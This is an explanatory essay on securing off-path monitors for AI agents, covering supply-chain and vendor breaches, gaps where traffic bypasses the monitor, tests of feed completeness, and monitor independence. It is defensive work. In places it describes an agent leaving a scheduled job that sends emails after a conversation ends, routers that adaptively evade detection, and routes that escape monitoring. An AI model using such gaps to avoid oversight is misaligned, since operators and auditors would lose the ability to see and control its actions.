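| Recipient of copies | The copied text, including stored copies | Late verdicts | None for the model |
| Recipient of metadata | Accounts, times and similar data | Late verdicts | None for the model |
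| Monitoring software on the operator's machine | Whatever the software's permissions allow | Whatever the software's permissions allow | Varies, but other secrets may be on the machine |

The last row can apply to any of the others, because an off-path monitor often needs a library inside the operator's application to make the callouts or copy the traffic. That library may have far more access than the monitoring service itself.

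An attacker can sometimes mislead a monitor without breaking into it, because the monitor has to read text that the attacker wrote. This is a reason to give the monitor only the tools and credentials it needs to return a verdict.

### The LiteLLM packages

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions had malicious code in the gateway's own server file. The code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys, and environment variables, the settings where operators often keep their model providers' keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that used LiteLLM's name but did not belong to the company. The malware also spread through Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, according to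 *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI.

Published accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report only after 79 minutes. *Incident Report* also gives more than 119,000 downloads, but this overstates the number of victims because automated build systems can download the same package many times.

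The gateway's position made it a valuable target, since one installation may hold keys for several model providers. But the malware could steal secrets without being on the request path, and would have taken the same kinds from a developer's laptop with LiteLLM installed. Code inside a running gateway could also have read prompts and changed replies, but LiteLLM reports only credential theft.

This matters for off-path monitoring because many operators use LiteLLM to make their callouts. An off-path monitor is outside the request path, but the gateway that queries it is still in it.

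The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used while preparing releases. PyPI traces the attack to a compromise of Trivy that exposed a credential for publishing packages. Trivy did not carry any of LiteLLM's customers' traffic, so its place outside the request path was no guide to the damage it could cause.

Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify an exact version and took the latest one. PyPI recommends a lock file, which records a hash of each approved package, and a "cooldown" that ignores very recent releases. A three-day cooldown would have avoided this attack, but it would delay an urgent security fix unless the operator made an exception.

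PyPI also supports attestations that show whether a release came through a project's normal publishing process. The attackers seem to have bypassed LiteLLM's process and uploaded the packages directly, which an attestation check could have revealed. The check would not have helped if they had inserted the same code into the normal process.

### Breaches away from the request path

The breach of Mixpanel in November 2025 shows that an off-path recipient may hold little data for an attacker to expose. Mixpanel was not a monitor and carried no model traffic. It received data about visitors to the website where OpenAI's business customers manage their accounts, which it used to measure how people used the site. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the attack began with a fraudulent text message.

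The attacker exported a dataset that could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, account identifiers, and browser and operating system details. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), it contained no chats, API requests, passwords or keys. OpenAI first described the victims as API users, then clarified in December that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the site.

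Because Mixpanel was off-path, the attacker could not use it to alter a model's reply. But the conversations stayed safe because OpenAI had never sent them to Mixpanel. An off-path monitor that received a mirrored copy of every chat could have leaked them all. OpenAI warned customers that someone might use even the limited data exposed to write convincing phishing messages. A customer who fell for one could then reveal a password that the breach itself had not exposed.

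Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. An operator may have to wait more than two weeks to learn exactly which data an outside recipient has lost, so it should keep its own record of what it sends.

The breach of Braintrust in May 2026 was more serious, although Braintrust too can work outside the request path. Developers use its platform to evaluate and monitor AI applications. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers entered one of its cloud accounts and probably gained access to the keys that customers use to call AI models. Braintrust confirmed that at least one customer was affected, and three others reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI providers. The company asked all customers to replace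 their stored keys.

Someone with a stolen key can run their own requests at the customer's expense, but the key alone does not let them intercept traffic between the customer and the model. Braintrust presumably stored the keys to run tests for its customers. A company that wants only verdicts on copied traffic has no reason to give the monitor such a key. If the monitor also runs tests, the customer can create a separate key with a low spending limit, which it can revoke without interrupting the main application.

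An outside service can also affect traffic through the settings it supplies. In June 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in LangSmith, a platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. An attacker could publish a ready-made agent whose settings sent its traffic through the attacker's proxy, which could capture the prompts and keys of anyone who adopted the agent. The flaw has since been fixed, and the report describes a possible attack rather than a known theft.

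A 2026 advisory in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a similar risk with prompts that applications load from LangSmith. These prompts can contain settings as well as text, and a malicious one could redirect an application's requests. An attacker with an organisation's LangSmith key could replace a prompt that its applications already load. An operator can avoid this by sending data to the monitoring platform without loading anything from it, or by reviewing each prompt and using only the reviewed version.

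### Traffic the monitor never receives

An off-path monitor can check only what the operator sends it. A gateway or library sends this traffic through callouts or copies, so the monitor misses any traffic that bypasses that component or passes through a part of it that does not report.

LiteLLM's integration with the security firm Lakera, for example, covers only "chat completions", one of several interfaces through which applications use models. Suppose the manufacturer builds its office agent on this interface and a developer later moves it to another one that LiteLLM supports. The agent would work as before, but Lakera would stop receiving its traffic, and someone checking a dashboard could mistake the drop in alerts for an improvement.

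Using two monitors does not necessarily close such gaps. According to LiteLLM, its integration with the security company Reco sends prompts for inspection before they reach the model, and its Microsoft Agent 365 integration sends for inspection tool calls made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. An operator using both would still have no check on a final answer that tells Dana the internal costs.

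Other traffic never reaches the gateway. A developer may call the model with a personal key, or another office may run its own copy of the agent. An agent may also leave behind a scheduled job that sends emails after the conversation ends, which is one of the routes that Toyoda and colleagues list. The operator can close some of these routes instead of monitoring them. It can give model keys only to the gateway, block other connections to model providers, and have the mail server accept the agent's messages only from the approved tool. Attempts to bypass the reporting component then fail instead of succeeding unseen. If a callout fails open, the requests that proceed are a smaller problem when the gateway records them.

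### Testing whether the feed is complete

The right test depends on whether the operator might be careless or dishonest. A careless operator loses records through faults it would want to know about, but a dishonest one can falsify any evidence its own systems produce.

Sequence numbers are the simplest defence against faults. The reporting component numbers each event, so a monitor that receives events 4,017, 4,018 and 4,020 can detect that 4,019 is missing. If the feed stops after 4,020, the monitor cannot determine whether more events followed, unless the component also sends its latest number every minute, even when there is no traffic. Sequence numbers reveal losses between the reporting component and the monitor, but a dishonest operator can still remove an event before it is numbered and leave no gap.

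Signed logs protect records from later changes. In a common design, each record *r*ᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

The operator signs the latest hash in the log and sends it to the monitor, for example once an hour. If someone then changes an earlier record, its hash and all later hashes change, so the log no longer matches the signed value. The monitor has to keep the old signed values itself, because an operator with the signing key could otherwise rewrite the log and sign it again. A match shows that the records have not changed since they were signed, but not that they were complete or true. If the software wrote "prices.xlsx" when the agent attached "internal_costs.xlsx", the false entry would still match the signed hash.

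An independent count can reveal events that the operator never recorded. Suppose the model provider counts 100,000 requests in a month and the monitor received 98,600, including 500 that were blocked before they reached the model. The provider never counted those 500, so the monitor is missing 1,900 requests, even though the totals differ by only 1,400. Matching individual request identifiers avoids this problem. The provider's count still excludes requests to models that the operator runs on its own machines and requests made through its accounts with other providers.

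Counting the actions themselves works better for some harms. If the mail server sent 412 messages from the agent's account and the monitor received only 409 calls to "Send email", three messages need an explanation. This comparison would also catch emails from a scheduled job if the job used the same account. The count cannot show whether the other 409 were permitted.

The monitor or an auditor can test the whole arrangement with a request whose correct handling is known in advance. The tester could use an ordinary customer account to ask the agent for a fictitious document that it must not disclose, then check whether the request appeared in the feed, whether the monitor flagged it, and whether the enforcement point stopped the reply. A successful test shows only that the feed, the monitor and the enforcement point worked for that request at that moment.

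If a fault drops 2% of requests at random, 50 tests have a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% chance of revealing it, and 149 tests are enough for 95%. Faults that aren't random are harder to detect. If all the missing traffic comes from one interface, no number of tests through another will reveal the fault, so testers need to cover every route they know about. A dishonest operator may also recognise the test accounts and treat them differently. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* reports that two of the 428 routers studied by Liu and colleagues used "adaptive evasion", which suggests that some intermediaries already adjust their behaviour to avoid detection.

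The table shows which problems each method would reveal, assuming that the monitor matches the provider's records by request identifier.

| Problem | Sequence numbers | Signed log | Provider's records | Test requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network loses a record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it is a test |
| Someone edits an old record | No | Yes | Only if the edit changes the identifier | No |
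| The operator removes a request before numbering it | No | No | Yes | Only if it is a test |
| An application uses an interface that does not report | No | No | Yes, on the same provider account | Only if a test uses that interface |
| The log names the wrong file | No | No | No | Only if a test involves that error |
| An employee uses another provider | No | No | No | No |

Only controls outside the feed, such as blocking other connections to model providers, can deal with traffic that bypasses it. Attestations from protected hardware cannot rule out such traffic, and RouteScan's auditor also relies on what the provider supplies.

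### The monitor's independence

The strongest of these checks need evidence from someone other than the operator, and the operator usually decides whether the monitor gets it. The operator also pays the monitor, selects its data and controls the enforcement point. This may do little harm when the operator mainly wants to protect itself. The manufacturer doesn't want Dana to see its costs, so it has good reason to give the monitor the data it needs. The conflict of interest is more serious when the monitor might find something that the operator would have to report to a regulator, or when customers rely on the monitor's assurance that the agent is safe.

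Relying on customers for payment can weaken a monitor's detection even if nobody asks it to overlook anything. Suppose the manufacturer compares two monitors on 10,000 calls, 100 of them unsafe. The first catches 90% of the unsafe calls and wrongly blocks 1% of the others, so it has 10 misses and 99 false alarms. The second catches 60% and wrongly blocks 0.1%, so it has 40 misses and about 10 false alarms. If the manufacturer discovers only a tenth of the misses, it sees one from the first monitor and four from the second. The second may still look better, because employees complain about false alarms while most of the harm stays hidden. Monitors that compete for such customers therefore have a reason to choose a lenient threshold. The manufacturer could expose the difference by testing both monitors on labelled examples before buying.

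Because the operator controls enforcement, a monitor may not learn whether anyone acted on its verdict. In Copilot Studio, the monitor can sometimes tell. If it blocks a tool call and a later callout includes that tool's output, the tool must have run. A monitor that receives a mirrored copy of the traffic can check whether an account it flagged is still active. In other arrangements, the operator would have to report the outcome of each verdict, and the monitor could compare a sample of those reports with outside records such as the mail server's.

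A clean report covers only the data the operator chose to send. If the monitor received 20% of the traffic, "no violations found" may be accurate for that share, but a customer would probably read it as a statement about all the traffic. A useful report would therefore include the share of traffic the monitor received, the interfaces and fields it covered, the number of verdicts that arrived late, and who paid for the work.

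Organisations that test AI models before release already publish some information of this kind. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes AEF-1, a voluntary standard that asks evaluators about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. In one such disclosure, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio said it had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than agreed, although the standard says at least 20 are often necessary. The disclosure lets readers judge how much weight the results deserve, but it did not give SecureBio more time. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in autumn 2026 do not moderate traffic, but their access can also be limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects which employees one group, Apollo Research, can speak to.

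An operator that wants outsiders to trust its monitor can give up some control by letting the model provider and the mail server send their counts directly to the monitor, agreeing to a fixed contract that it cannot cancel because of an unwelcome finding, and allowing the monitor to tell customers or a regulator when the feed is incomplete. These steps don't let the monitor stop an action. To allow that, the operator would have to hand part of the enforcement point to someone else, for example by having the mail server hold the agent's messages until it receives a signed approval from the monitor. The monitor could then block a forbidden email even if the operator's own software ignored its verdict, but a fault at the monitor would also stop the manufacturer's legitimate mail.
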